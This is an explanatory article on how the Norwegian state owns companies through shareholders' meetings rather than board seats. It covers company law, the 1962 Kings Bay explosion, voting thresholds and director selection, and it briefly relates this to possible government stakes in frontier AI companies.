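# State ownership exercised through the shareholders' meeting instead of board seats

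## What does it mean to own a company through its shareholders' meeting?

Under state ownership through the shareholders' meeting, a government owns shares in a company but takes no part in running it. The government makes decisions only by voting its shares at the formal meetings of owners. No minister or ministry official sits on the board, the group of directors who manage or oversee the company. Norway has used this arrangement, called the arm's-length model for short, since the early 2000s for companies as different as an oil producer, a bank and a national opera. How much power it leaves a government depends on which decisions owners, directors and executives each make.

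### Owners, board and chief executive

A limited company is a legal person separate from its owners. It can sign contracts, borrow money and go bankrupt, and its owners can normally lose only what they invested. Someone has to act on its behalf, and company law in Norway, as in most countries, divides that job among three layers.

*How state ownership is exercised*, part of a 2022 Norwegian Government white paper to parliament, sets out the central provision of Norwegian company law: "The shareholders exercise supreme authority in the company through the general meeting". (General meeting is the Norwegian legal term for the shareholders' meeting.) The owners usually meet once a year and can ask for an extraordinary meeting in between. They elect directors and set their pay, approve the accounts and the dividend, choose the auditor, and amend the articles of association, which are the company's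 rulebook. Some of these decisions need a larger majority than others. Owners hold this authority only through the meeting, so a shareholder with 40 per cent of the shares has 40 per cent of the votes there but no right to give orders to anyone in the company outside it.

The board manages the company. It organises the business, adopts plans and budgets, and supervises daily management. The OECD, which writes common standards for its mostly wealthy member states, says in its Principles of Corporate Governance that boards also guide strategy, oversee large investments and acquisitions, decide how much risk the company will accept, and select the chief executive and replace them when necessary. The chief executive, whom Norwegian law calls the general manager, carries out the board's decisions and handles daily operations.

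The *Norwegian Public Limited Liability Companies Act* (1997) separates the board from management by barring the general manager from the board. Many other countries allow a single board on which executives and outside directors sit together. In a company with more than 50 employees, the Act also lets a majority of them demand up to a third of the board seats, and at least two, so even an owner with every share may not choose every director. Some large companies also have a corporate assembly, in which representatives of shareholders and employees elect the board and decide on very large investments. Few companies with state ownership still have one.

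Owners who act through the shareholders' meeting mostly judge a company's results and choose the people who oversee it. Suppose an aluminium producer without a corporate assembly is considering a new smelter. The chief executive proposes it, the board approves or rejects it, and the chief executive builds it if the board approves. The shareholders normally have no vote on it. If the smelter loses money, they can elect different directors at the next meeting, but the smelter will already have been built.

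### Whom a director serves

A Norwegian board's primary obligation is to the company as an independent legal entity, not to whoever put its members on the board. Members who fail in their duties can personally face damages claims and criminal charges. The OECD describes a duty of care, which requires directors to inform themselves properly and act diligently, and a duty of loyalty, which they owe to the company and all its shareholders, even where one shareholder controls the company. On this view, a board should not act as "an assembly of individual representatives from various constituencies".

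This is awkward for a government that wants, for example, to keep a loss-making plant open because the region has few other jobs. If closure is plainly in the company's interest, even the directors the government proposed must vote for it. They may consider the interests of the workforce and the community, as the OECD text encourages, but they must not treat the government's wish as an order.

It is less certain how far the duty binds directors in practice. A shareholder who can elect and remove most of the board does not need to issue orders, since directors who want another term can usually guess what that shareholder wants. The OECD text acknowledges this by calling even-handedness particularly important in companies where one owner can in effect select most or all of the directors. The duty limits what a state can openly demand of the directors it proposes, but the state keeps the influence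 that comes with choosing them.

### How a state can influence a company it partly owns

The most direct way for a state to take part in a company's decisions is to put an official on the board. A civil servant who becomes a director reads the board's papers, hears the executives answer questions and votes on who should be chief executive. The official learns about the company's affairs early and in detail, and has one vote among several. The official also takes on a director's duty to the company while remaining a government employee, and the two loyalties can conflict, most obviously when the official's own ministry regulates the industry. A weaker version is to appoint an observer, who attends board meetings without voting. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that sits above the AI developer OpenAI, did this when it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its own board and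 made him an observer on the board of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC.

A state can instead confine itself to voting its shares. The owners then elect directors, the directors appoint a chief executive, and the chief executive runs the company. Between shareholders' meetings, the ministry that holds the shares (the owner ministry) can still talk to the company. In Norway, the owner ministry meets each company regularly to ask questions and offer opinions, a practice known as owner dialogue. The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries' *How state ownership is exercised* (2023) describes this dialogue as input to the company, not instructions or orders. Anything that requires the owners' approval has to go to the shareholders' meeting.

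A state also has powers over companies that don't depend on owning shares. It makes the laws, issues licences, sets fees and sends inspectors. It is often a customer too, and sometimes by far the largest. Nærings- og fiskeridepartementet's *Statens eierrapport 2025*, the Norwegian trade ministry's yearly report on state ownership, shows that the state paid NOK 122 billion in purchases and grants in 2025 to Helse Sør-Øst, the health authority for the south-east of the country, whose operating revenue was NOK 129 billion. A body that gets so much of its income from the state has to listen to it, whoever sits on the board. Lending can also give a state influence, and can turn into ownership. The Norwegian state held a hybrid loan, a form of debt with some features of share capital, in the airline Norwegian Air Shuttle. During 2025 it sold part of the loan back to the airline, converted the rest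 into shares and then sold the shares.

Regulation can bind every company in an industry, while a shareholder can vote only in companies whose shares it holds. The OECD's *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) also distinguish regulation from ownership when defining control. A state that can appoint most of a company's directors may well control it, and if it does, the company counts as a state-owned enterprise. Influence through genuine regulation normally does not count as control.

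The same Guidelines describe two opposite ways state ownership can go wrong. Politicians may meddle, which blurs responsibility and makes the company less efficient, or the state may be so passive and distant that insiders run the company for their own benefit. Putting an official on the board increases the risk of meddling, while a government that only votes at shareholders' meetings is more likely to notice trouble late.

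### The Norwegian rule and its reach

The Norwegian state has no representatives on company boards. Civil servants may not stand for election to a company's board if their ministry or agency regularly handles matters of material importance to that company or its industry. Government ministers and their political staff, as a general rule, may not hold directorships at all. The state proposes or supports other candidates, chiefly for their expertise, and votes for them at the shareholders' meeting. The Norwegian Government has told parliament that the minister has no authority within the company outside that meeting. The state must use other means, such as legislation, to pursue aims unrelated to its goal as an owner. The government also says this framework has gradually won broad political agreement. The state still describes itself as an active owner that assesses every board each year, tells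 companies what it expects of them, and replaces directors when results disappoint.

The rule covers a large part of the Norwegian economy. According to Nærings- og fiskeridepartementet, at the end of 2025 13 ministries managed holdings in 68 companies with more than 333,000 employees, and the state's stakes were worth NOK 1,296 billion. The government sorts nearly all of these companies into two categories by its goals for them.

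| | Category 1: commercial companies | Category 2: companies with public policy goals |
|---|---|---|
| State's goal as owner | Highest possible return over time, in a sustainable manner | Sustainable and most efficient possible attainment of public policy goals |
| Companies | 20 | 44 |
| Employees | 147,345 | 185,751 |
| Value of the state's stakes | NOK 1,073 billion | NOK 222 billion |
| Examples | Equinor, oil and gas (67%); Telenor, telecoms (53.97%); DNB, banking (34%) | Four regional health authorities, the railway network owner Bane NOR, the broadcaster NRK (all 100%) |

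Four other companies fall outside both categories. The total value should be read with care because it adds the market value of listed shares to the book value of everything else, and the book value of a hospital group is a poor guide to what it is worth. Equinor alone accounts for nearly a third of the total.

The split matters because the state's position differs so much between the two groups. The state is usually the only owner of a category 2 company, and often also its main funder and the author of the laws it works under, so a ministry that stays off the board still has many other ways to influence it. Category 1 companies mostly compete with private firms. The state owns 12 of the 20 outright, but the eight it shares with other investors make up about four fifths of the category's value. Its stakes in the largest of these eight tend to be just above a third, a half or two thirds of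 the shares, the levels at which Norwegian law gives a shareholder more power.

Those eight are the nearest Norwegian parallel to a government with a stake in an AI company. Some of them also matter for national security. The state owns half of Kongsberg Gruppen, a defence and technology group, and half of the ammunition maker Nammo, and gives civil protection and emergency preparedness as one of its reasons. Both companies are still in category 1, where the state's goal as owner is return, and follow the same rule about boards as the bank and the telephone company.

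### Why the choice matters for frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments worry about a few decisions these companies make: whether to train a more powerful model, how well to guard it against theft, and when to release it. The board and the executives make these decisions, so a shareholder who only votes at the shareholders' meeting does not take part in them.

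At OpenAI, safety decisions sit with the company's leadership and a board committee. OpenAI (2025), an account of its safety practices written for the Paris AI summit, describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that assesses risks and makes recommendations to leadership, and a Safety and Security Committee of the board that oversees major releases and can delay one until it is satisfied. That committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also covers the operating company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, is guarded about the committee's power, writing that it "supposedly" can halt a release. The group also notes that when the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of stockholders. If a government held shares in the company, the directors would therefore owe their duty to the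 stated mission, and not to the government's investment, on the questions the government cared about most.

The main document at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for judging catastrophic risks and deciding on development and deployment. The company can rewrite the policy, and in February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. A board member and an executive explained the change. Between 24 February and 8 July, Anthropic issued five versions of the policy. In those four and a half months, a Norwegian ministry on its ordinary calendar would have attended at most one yearly shareholders' meeting and one or two of its quarterly meetings with the company.

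The comparison had little practical relevance until recently. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders had both shown interest in the United States taking shares in AI companies. By July, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea that leading AI companies give 5 per cent of their equity to a US sovereign fund, which is an investment fund owned by the state. By comparison, the smallest stake the Norwegian state reported in any listed company for 2025 was 12 per cent.

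## Why does Norway keep its officials off company boards?

In the years after the Second World War, civil servants sat on the boards of Norwegian state companies. A mining disaster in 1962 showed how hard it was to determine who was accountable for such a company. In 1969–70, the Storting, Norway's parliament, considered whether officials should serve as directors. Governments have kept them off boards ever since, though their stated reasons have varied.

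### Officials as directors after 1945

Private capital was scarce in post-war Norway, so the state paid for much of the industry that politicians wanted. According to *Why the State is an owner*, the historical part of the Norwegian Government's 2022–23 white paper, the state put money into an ironworks, a coke works, the aluminium producer Årdal og Sunndal Verk and the airline SAS. It also acquired a large stake in the industrial group Norsk Hydro.

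The state usually set up such businesses as limited companies. Where it owned all the shares, the minister alone made up the shareholders' meeting. The law professor Johs. Andenæs, quoted by the justice ministry (Justisdepartementet, 1963), thought this rather artificial and saw the meeting as really an occasion for the minister to give the board directives. Official inquiries in 1948, 1953 and 1957 nevertheless accepted the limited company as constitutional, and they assumed that ministers would not get too involved in management.

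Civil servants could be directors of these companies, and even chair them. Karl Skjerdal, who chaired the state-owned coal company Kings Bay Kull Comp., was a departementsråd, the highest civil service post in a ministry. A Storting committee had concluded in 1957 that an official on a board acted for the company and not for the ministry. These documents do not show how common it was for officials to serve on boards.

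### The Kings Bay explosion and the fall of a government

Kings Bay mined coal at Ny-Ålesund in the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard. On 5 November 1962 an explosion in one of its mines killed 21 men. It was the company's fourth fatal explosion in 14 years. *Om eksplosjonsulykken på Svalbard (Ny Ålesund) 5. november 1962* (Kommunal- og arbeidsdepartementet, 1963), the labour ministry's report to the Storting, lists the earlier ones: 15 men died in December 1948, nine in January 1952 and 19 in March 1953.

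The authorities therefore had plenty of warning. The commission that investigated the 1953 explosion blamed it on blasting while gas was present, which was already banned, and also found poor ventilation. The following year, a public prosecutor noted that nobody had yet adopted safety regulations for the mines, and recommended closing the case without charges. In 1955 a Storting committee reported that the mining companies seemed to have largely complied with the orders they had received since. The Storting approved the report unanimously and without debate.

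After the 1962 explosion, the industry minister, Kjell Holler, appointed a preliminary inquiry, and Skjerdal travelled north with it as the company's chairman. A fire kept the investigators out of the mine. They questioned 25 witnesses and left after a week for fear of being frozen in. A second commission, led by the judge Per Tønseth, took over in January 1963. It questioned Skjerdal, and its report of 27 May criticised both the company's management and the labour inspectorate (Granskningskommisjonen, 1963). Holler's last day as minister was 3 July 1963 (Sikt, *Kjell Holler*).

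Three days later Justisdepartementet completed a note on how far ministers answer for state businesses. It distinguished criminal from political responsibility. A special court could punish a minister who, for example, neglected the proper management of state property. Political responsibility meant that a minister had to resign if the Storting passed a vote of no confidence, and the Storting could decide for itself what deserved one.

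The ministry argued that ministers had a narrow legal duty. The Constitution requires the government to manage state property as the Storting decides and for the public good. But the ministry reasoned that if the Storting has chosen the limited company, it has also accepted the division of work in company law, and nobody can expect the minister to interfere more than that law provides for. It also argued that the board and the chief executive know the business best, and that a ministry is not especially suited to technical or commercial decisions. It concluded that ministers had to exercise some control as owners, but had no duty to check that a state company followed safety rules unless something particular gave them cause.

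This was more complicated when a civil servant sat on the board. As a director he formally served the company, but the ministry conceded that his duties there could in practice be hard to separate from his duties as an official. If he neglected the company, critics could say that he had also failed in his ministry job. Justisdepartementet doubted that this could make the minister criminally liable, but it thought the Storting might hold the minister politically responsible. The passage describes Skjerdal's position exactly, although it does not name him.

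The opposing case appears in *To flertall*, a speech from the Storting debate that followed, archived by Virksomme ord. The speaker argued that boards easily put off things like systematic training because they cost money. An earlier Storting decision on the mines had aimed to stop the Kings Bay board from doing this, and had given the minister a constitutional duty to control safety actively. The government had instead left most things as they were.

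The two positions were closer than they look, because Justisdepartementet had accepted that a particular cause could oblige a minister to act, and there was a strong case that three earlier explosions and a decision by the Storting were such a cause. In August 1963 a majority in the Storting voted no confidence in Einar Gerhardsen's Labour government, which resigned. A coalition under the Conservative John Lyng governed for about four weeks before Labour returned.

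This outcome was unusual. Justisdepartementet had asked how six other West European countries handled such cases. It found serious accidents in nationalised coal mines, but no example of a minister who had faced even political consequences, though it admitted that the survey was patchy for lack of time. In Norway, the company form gave a minister a respectable legal defence but very little political protection. If a senior official chaired the board, a ministry would also find it hard to argue that it had been unable to see what the company was doing.

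### The decision of 1969–70 and the rule today

In its 1969–70 session, the Storting dealt with the appointment of civil servants to boards, councils and similar bodies. The government had presented its view in Report No. 9, and a Storting committee responded in Recommendation No. 91. The Norwegian Government still cites both documents as the background to the present bar on officials. It does not mention Kings Bay there, so it is an inference that the explosion led directly to the rule. The inference is plausible because the justice ministry had described the problem of officials having two sets of duties only a few years earlier.

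The bar now stands in the Personnel Handbook for State Employees. Separate rules cover elected politicians.

| Who | What they may not do | Source of the rule | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servants and senior officials in ministries and other central government bodies | Stand for election to a company's board if their ministry or agency regularly considers matters of material importance to that company or its industry | Personnel Handbook, with reference to the documents of 1969–70 | None stated |
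| Members of the Storting | Take office in companies subject to the Storting's control | Storting decision, with reference to a committee recommendation of 1976–77 | Members who are not expected to stand for re-election |
| Ministers and their political staff | Keep or accept directorships, paid or unpaid | Handbook for political leadership | Various positions that the government considers unproblematic |

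Whether a civil servant may join a company's board depends on what their employer does, regardless of their own tasks. An energy ministry official who works only on staff pensions could not join an oil company's board, because the ministry regularly decides matters that affect oil companies. Read literally, the rule would allow an official from an unrelated ministry to join, but the state's wider practice of having no representatives on boards prevents this.

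The government's stated purpose is to prevent doubts about impartiality and "constellations that weaken trust in the public administration's decisions". If the oil company applied for a licence while an energy ministry official sat on its board, a competitor that lost out would have reason to suspect favouritism, even if the official had no part in handling the application. The present rationale is therefore mainly to protect the ministry's other work, whereas the worry in 1963 was who would take the blame for the company's work.

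The government gives no separate reason for the rule on members of the Storting, but a plausible one is that the Storting supervises how ministers manage state companies, so a member who sat on such a board would help supervise the results of their own decisions. The exception for members who are about to leave fits this reading, since they will soon stop supervising. A 2015 law deals with a related problem by letting the state impose a waiting period on politicians and officials who move to jobs outside government.

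Two of these prohibitions are in handbooks and one is in a decision of the Storting. None is in company law, so a government could put officials on boards without amending the companies acts. After the proceedings of 1969–70, however, it could hardly do so without going back to the Storting.

### The "costly lessons" and the white paper of 2002

Keeping officials off boards did not by itself make the state a disciplined owner. Well into the 1980s, governments often put national production, jobs and regional development ahead of profitability. They covered large losses and put off restructuring, and boards and managers paid too little attention to commercial results. The government itself cites the ironworks Norsk Jernverk as an example. The Storting approved it in 1946 to make Norway more self-sufficient in steel, and production began in 1955. Demand for steel weakened from the mid-1970s,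 but the Storting did not decide to end state ownership until 1988, at a restructuring cost of NOK 983 million. The former naval shipyard at Horten had gone into liquidation the year before, and the state oil company Statoil was struggling with a huge cost overrun at its Mongstad refinery.

The Norwegian Government's *Why the state is an owner*, a chapter of its 2019–20 white paper, gives "some costly lessons learnt" as the reason the state began to professionalise its ownership in the late 1990s. Until then, Norway had rules about who could be a director but no general policy on how the state should behave as an owner. The chapter also cites historians who see Norway's large state holdings as the product of pragmatic choices in individual cases.

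The companies were changing too. During the 1990s the state turned its telephone agency into Telenor and its power agency into two companies, one for generation and one for the grid. It also took over much of the banking system in a financial crisis and later sold most of it. The state then listed Telenor and Statoil on the stock exchange, Statoil in 2001. A minister who favoured jobs over profit in a wholly owned ironworks was spending the state's money. In a listed company, the same choice would also cost private shareholders, who had bought their shares on the understanding that the company would be run for all its owners.

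The first white paper on ownership policy followed in 2002, under the centre-right government of Kjell Magne Bondevik. It based state ownership on generally accepted principles of corporate governance. The government wanted ownership decisions to be transparent and based on professional analysis, so that the state would not act arbitrarily. It also separated the state's role as owner from its roles as lawmaker and regulator.

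The Norwegian Government's *Organisation of state ownership*, a chapter of the 2006–07 white paper, summarises the state's policy in ten principles. One is that "ownership decisions and resolutions shall be made at the general meeting". Two others say that the board should have competence, capacity and diversity, and that it should control the management independently on the owners' behalf. The rest call for equal treatment of all shareholders and openness about what the state owns, and cover capital structure, executive pay, the board's own work and the company's responsibility to its stakeholders. None of the ten mentions civil servants, but several would be hard to reconcile with an official bringing a ministry's wishes into the boardroom.

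### More active ownership without board seats

The title of the 2002 white paper called for a "smaller and better" state ownership. Jens Stoltenberg's Labour-led coalition titled its 2006–07 paper "An active and long-term ownership", and Jonas Gahr Støre's government promised in 2022 that ownership would be "greener and more active". These two governments were probably the most likely to put officials back on boards, but neither did.

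The 2006–07 paper kept the bars on politicians and officials serving on company boards, on the grounds that a conflict could arise if the state's interests did not fully coincide with those of all the shareholders. In listed companies, the state would instead seek a place on the committees that propose directors, and use it to make sure that the boards of large companies included people with insight into matters of public interest.

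In 2022 the government proposed more expertise and capacity for the central ownership unit in the trade ministry, so that the state could better judge companies' goals and strategies. It also planned to explain its votes more often, even when it voted for a board's proposal, and to meet whole boards once a year where that seemed useful. It remained cautious about giving instructions on individual matters. One reason, which would have been familiar in 1963, was that if ministers use the shareholders' meeting to take decisions that normally belong to the board, they may change what the Storting can hold them responsible for.

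No newer white paper had replaced the 2022–23 one by the autumn of 2026. Universitetet i Bergen's *Universitetets forvaltning av statens eierinteresser* (2026), a September paper on the companies in which the state university manages shares, still uses the ownership white paper and the ten principles as guidance. The trade minister, Cecilie Myrseth, restated the usual division of work between owner and board in her foreword to the June ownership report from Nærings- og fiskeridepartementet. A month later, in the newspaper Klassekampen, Dingsøyr (2026) described Myrseth in *En general uten hær* ("A general without an army") as managing NOK 1,000 billion in listed shares that she is not allowed to touch.

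The state's auditors have recently pressed the ministries to be more open. Stortinget's *Innst. 114 S*, a committee report from the 2025–26 session, describes a disagreement between the Office of the Auditor General and four ministers over whether owner ministries should publish their own assessments of how well companies meet the state's expectations. The auditors accepted that the white paper does not directly require this, but pointed to its promises of active ownership and transparency.

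## What can the Norwegian state decide at a shareholders' meeting, and what must it leave to the board?

Two provisions in Norway's companies acts determine most of what a minister can do as an owner. Section 5-1 makes the shareholders' meeting the company's highest authority, and section 6-12 gives management to the board, so the board runs the company unless the meeting steps in. The lawyers Knudsen and Fagernæs (2017) work out the consequences in a 71-page memo, *Statsrådens forvaltning av statens eierskap i selskaper som staten eier alene*, which the Norwegian Government cites throughout its 2022–23 white paper.

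### How a decision reaches the meeting

The Storting can instruct a minister on how to use the state's shares, but only by a formal vote. Remarks in a committee report or a debate matter politically but are not binding. Even a formal instruction does not bind the company until the minister gets the shareholders' meeting to adopt it. Knudsen and Fagernæs report that the Storting passed 393 formal requests to the government in the 2015–16 session, up from 20 in 2006–07, but that relatively few such requests concern state ownership.

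A minister also needs the Storting's consent to change the size of the state's stake, which is why Equinor's shareholders regularly vote on redeeming some of the state's shares. When a company buys its own shares on the stock exchange and cancels them, every remaining owner's percentage rises. To keep the state's stake from growing without the Storting's consent, the state lets the company redeem a matching portion of the state's shares. Shareholders approved such a redemption on 12 May 2026, according to Equinor's *Annual general meeting 2026* (2026).

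Shareholders who cannot wait for the annual meeting to deal with a problem can demand an extraordinary one. Under the Public Limited Liability Companies Act, this takes at least 5 per cent of the share capital and a written demand that states the matter, and the board must then hold the meeting within a month. An unlisted public company must give two weeks' notice and a listed one 21 days, though the listed company's shareholders can cut this to 14 days for extraordinary meetings if they can vote electronically. In a private limited company, the form that most wholly state-owned companies take, the demand requires 10 per cent of the capital and the minimum notice is one week. A ministry that wants to replace the board of a listed company would therefore wait at least two or three weeks, plus the time the board takes to send the notice.

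The state can act faster when it owns every share, because the owners of a private company may decide matters without meeting in person if they all agree. Knudsen and Fagernæs advise ministries to do this only for routine matters, and the ministry must still notify the Auditor General.

The company prepares most of the agenda, but the ministry must assess each item itself before voting, and gather more information if the company's papers don't provide enough. The chair of the board and the general manager must attend the meeting. In a wholly owned company, a director or general manager who disagrees with the minister's decision must have the disagreement recorded in the minutes, which gives the Storting a written record of each side's position.

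### What 34, 51 and 67 per cent of the votes can do

Suppose that a listed company has no corporate assembly and 100 million shares with one vote each, and that every shareholder votes. Ordinary decisions need more than half of the votes, and decisions that change the company's basic structure need two thirds. The table shows what the state could do alone with three different stakes.

| Decision | 34 million votes | 51 million votes | 67 million votes |
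|---|---|---|---|
| Elect or remove the shareholders' directors, approve the accounts, choose the auditor | Needs other owners | Can carry | Can carry |
| Set the dividend, up to the amount the board accepts | Needs other owners | Can carry | Can carry |
| Give the board an instruction | Needs other owners | Can carry, within legal limits | Can carry, within legal limits |
| Change the articles, merge or split the company, issue new shares, dissolve the company | Can block | Can block | Can carry |
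| Pay a higher dividend than the board accepts | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot |
| Force the other owners to sell their shares | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot (takes 90 per cent) |

If the board proposes a merger with a foreign rival and the government opposes it, the state can stop the merger with a blocking minority of 34 million of the 100 million votes. The merger needs just under 66.7 million votes, and the other owners have only 66 million. But the state cannot dismiss the directors who proposed it. With 51 million votes, the state can both stop the merger and dismiss the directors. With 67 million, it could also rewrite the articles on its own, for example to narrow the kinds of business the company may enter.

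A blocking minority also lets the state keep a company's registered office where it is, because the articles must name the municipality and the state can block changes to them. Successive governments have valued this, and it helps explain why the state holds just over a third of a bank such as DNB. However, a board can still move many jobs and functions abroad without changing the articles.

The state's stakes in DNB, Telenor and Equinor are close to the three levels in the example. In practice, the state often has a larger share of the votes cast than of the shares, because not everyone votes. According to Altinn, the Norwegian authorities' website for businesses, an ordinary majority means more than half of the votes cast. If fewer than 34 million of the other 66 million shares are voted, the state can elect the directors with its 34 million. A state with 51 million votes reaches two thirds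 if the other owners cast no more than 25.5 million of their 49 million. A government cannot count on low turnout, though, because other owners are most likely to vote when the matter is contentious. If the state has exactly half of the votes and everyone else opposes it on a matter that needs an ordinary majority, the vote is tied, and the person chairing the meeting normally breaks the tie.

Norwegian governments have chosen not to seek more votes than their shares give them. Some countries have used a "golden share", a single share that gives the government a veto. The Norwegian Government noted in its 2006–07 white paper that Norway has no tradition of such shares and that the EU allows them only in very special circumstances. Governments of different parties had also held that an owner's influence should match the capital it has put in. Norwegian law permits classes of shares with different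 rights if the company's articles provide for them. But splitting existing equal shares into separate classes takes a unanimous vote, according to the Chambers legal guide. So a state that wanted a special class of shares could create one much more easily before private investors came in.

### Giving the board an instruction

If the state controls a majority of the votes, it can have the shareholders' meeting instruct the board on a general policy or a single business decision. The directors then have to comply or resign. On paper, a minister with 51 per cent of an aluminium producer could order the board to build a smelter that it had rejected.

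However, an instruction must not break the law or the articles, and the board has no duty to obey one that does. The articles state the company's line of business, so a minister who wanted the aluminium producer to run a ferry service would first need two thirds of the votes to change them.

If a company has other owners, the minister must also respect their interests. All shares carry equal rights, and section 5-21 prohibits the meeting from adopting anything likely to give some shareholders, or anyone else, an unreasonable advantage at the expense of other shareholders or the company. If the state owned 67 per cent of the aluminium producer and ordered it to keep a loss-making plant open to save jobs, the government would get the political benefit, while private shareholders would bear 33 øre of every krone lost.

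Under section 5-21, whether an advantage is unreasonable depends on its size, the company's position and the circumstances in general. The state can still pursue some aims beyond profit, such as keeping a head office in Norway, but its legal risk grows as the cost to the other owners rises.

If the state owns all the shares, there are no other owners to protect, and the minister may order the company to do something unprofitable. The Norwegian Government has held that the state should then pay the company separately for the work. If a minister goes too far in running a company that later fails, creditors may try to recover their losses from the state. Knudsen and Fagernæs find it unclear whether Norwegian courts would ever set aside an owner's limited liability. They are more certain that an owner can owe damages for harm it causes deliberately or negligently, for instance by giving an unlawful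 instruction that the board carries out.

The state is therefore cautious about instructions because of liability as well as the minister's accountability to the Storting. Directors may also take an instruction as a sign that they have lost the owner's trust, and resign. Some of these reasons concern the company's interests, but others mainly concern the state's finances and the minister's position in the Storting.

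A majority owner seldom needs to give instructions, because the meeting can remove directors at any time without giving a reason. Knudsen and Fagernæs regard this as the normal remedy when trust has broken down. In their view, a board heading for conflict with its dominant owner could not last.

The state has sometimes used a standing instruction where it had a direct interest of its own. In May 2001, shortly before Statoil's stock exchange listing, its shareholders' meeting adopted an instruction on how the company should sell the state's oil and gas together with its own. The instruction still applies. The 2026 meeting at Equinor agreed, on the board's recommendation, that it could be adjusted to changes in the market, including its principles for pricing and for allocating sales. General rules of this kind, known to investors in advance, raise fewer difficulties than an order about one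 oil field.

### Extra powers in companies the state owns outright

Section 20-4 gives the state three additional powers over limited companies it wholly owns. The shareholders' meeting can approve a higher dividend than the board proposed. It elects the shareholders' directors itself, even if the company has a corporate assembly. The government can also review certain decisions of the assembly or the board if important social considerations call for it.

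The review power covers investments that are large relative to the company's resources, and reorganisations that mean major changes for the workforce. It belongs to the government as a whole, sitting as the King in Council, and not to the minister who votes the shares. The government can use it without going through the shareholders' meeting, so it is an exception to the principle behind section 5-1. If a wholly owned railway company with a corporate assembly decided to close its main workshop, the government could in principle reverse the decision on the ground that the town depended on the workshop.

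No government had ever done so when Knudsen and Fagernæs wrote in 2017. They do not explain why. One plausible reason is that a minister who owns all the shares can replace the board, and can usually also use budgets and legislation. Another is that most wholly owned companies have no corporate assembly, so the minister can normally reach the same result with an instruction. Some wholly owned companies must also submit important matters to the ministry before the board decides.

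The state has none of these powers in a company with even one private shareholder. The shareholders' meeting there cannot raise the dividend above what the board accepts. If the company has a corporate assembly, the meeting also cannot overrule it on large investments or major reorganisations. Equinor has a corporate assembly, so the state cannot use the shareholders' meeting to reverse the assembly's decision on a very large investment, even though it has two thirds of the votes.

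### How the state chooses directors

Because the state leaves so much to boards, it puts considerable work into choosing them. Directors normally serve for up to two years, but the ministry assesses all of them every year. Officials consider what each person has contributed, whether the board has the right expertise, and how the board works with management. In wholly owned companies, officials interview the general manager and all the state-elected directors, and try to interview the employees' directors too. The ministry then picks the candidates itself and elects them at the shareholders' meeting.

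Most partly owned companies have a nomination committee instead. The shareholders' meeting elects the committee, which assesses the board, looks for candidates and proposes them to the shareholders. The companies acts do not require a nomination committee, but separate rules require one for large financial institutions. The Norwegian Code of Practice for Corporate Governance, which is aimed mainly at listed companies, recommends one.

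The state normally proposes an employee of the owner ministry as a member of the nomination committee. This allows a civil servant who may not sit on the board to help choose its members. The committee usually hears how the board rates its own work, and it interviews directors and possible candidates. Its members therefore learn a good deal about how well the board functions, but they do not take part in its decisions.

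The official's role on the committee is a little ambiguous. Knudsen and Fagernæs explain that committee members serve the company, so the ministry cannot instruct its own employee on whom to propose. But they think it natural for the employee to keep colleagues informed and to make sure the minister supports the committee's proposal. It is hard to see how an official could do this and remain wholly independent of the minister. The state does not have to vote for the committee's candidates, although shareholders usually do.

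Ministry officials may also ask possible directors about the state's expectations of the company and take their answers into account. The legal memo advises ministries to be more careful after the election, and to have contact with individual directors only with the rest of the board's understanding. The state can therefore best influence a director's general outlook before the election.

In some companies a corporate assembly elects the board, so the state influences the choice of board members only indirectly. Companies with more than 200 employees must have an assembly unless they agree with their employees to do without one, in return for more employee representation on the board. Most have made that agreement, and a 2015 count found only 17 companies that still had an assembly. Shareholders elect two thirds of the assembly's members and employees elect the rest. In 2026 Equinor's shareholders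 elected members for terms that run until 2028. The state controls that vote with its 67 per cent of the shares.

### Owner dialogue and the limits on information

Officials meet with a company quarterly to go through its results, its prospects and its work on the state's expectations. These meetings form the core of owner dialogue, and officials arrange others on particular subjects. The board decides who represents the company, but the state normally asks the chair to attend regularly if the company is wholly owned, and as often as possible if it is not.

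These meetings influence boards even though they have no legal force. For example, the state cannot make a partly owned company pay a higher dividend than its board accepts, but the ministry tells the boards of commercial companies what dividend it expects before they make their proposals. It also gives them a long-term target for returns, which generally applies for up to five years. A board can disagree, but it knows that the same ministry will assess its work and vote on its members.

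A ministry could easily end up controlling a company through hints. Knudsen and Fagernæs warn ministries against informal signals that a company might take for orders, because such signals leave it unclear who made a decision. If a company acts on one and causes harm, the state may share liability. Ministries also have no direct authority over a company's subsidiaries. The parent company's board votes the shares in a subsidiary, so the ministry has to raise any concerns with the parent.

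The state has no special right to information, and in a partly owned company it normally gets no more than other shareholders do. The board may tell large owners more if it has good reason to think that this serves the company and all its shareholders. It might do so when a transaction needs the large owners' votes, or when it expects an event to attract much attention. The ministry cannot demand this information.

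At the shareholders' meeting, any owner can question the directors and the general manager. They must answer questions that bear on the accounts or on matters they have put to the vote. They can refuse other questions if answering would do the company disproportionate harm. Everyone at the meeting hears the answers, so this is a poor way to learn about anything sensitive. Inside information, meaning unpublished facts that could move the share price, generally stays secret even when an owner asks about it.

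An owner with a majority of the votes has stronger options. The meeting can order the board to disclose almost anything about the company, including facts the company has promised a business partner to keep confidential, but not facts that a statute makes secret. It can also order an investigation. Knudsen and Fagernæs think a majority owner will rarely want one, since it signals distrust and can be expensive. In one case, investigators asked for more than NOK 44 million, which a court cut to NOK 30 million. Most majority owners would rather replace the board. An owner would also order disclosure or an investigation only if it already suspected a problem.

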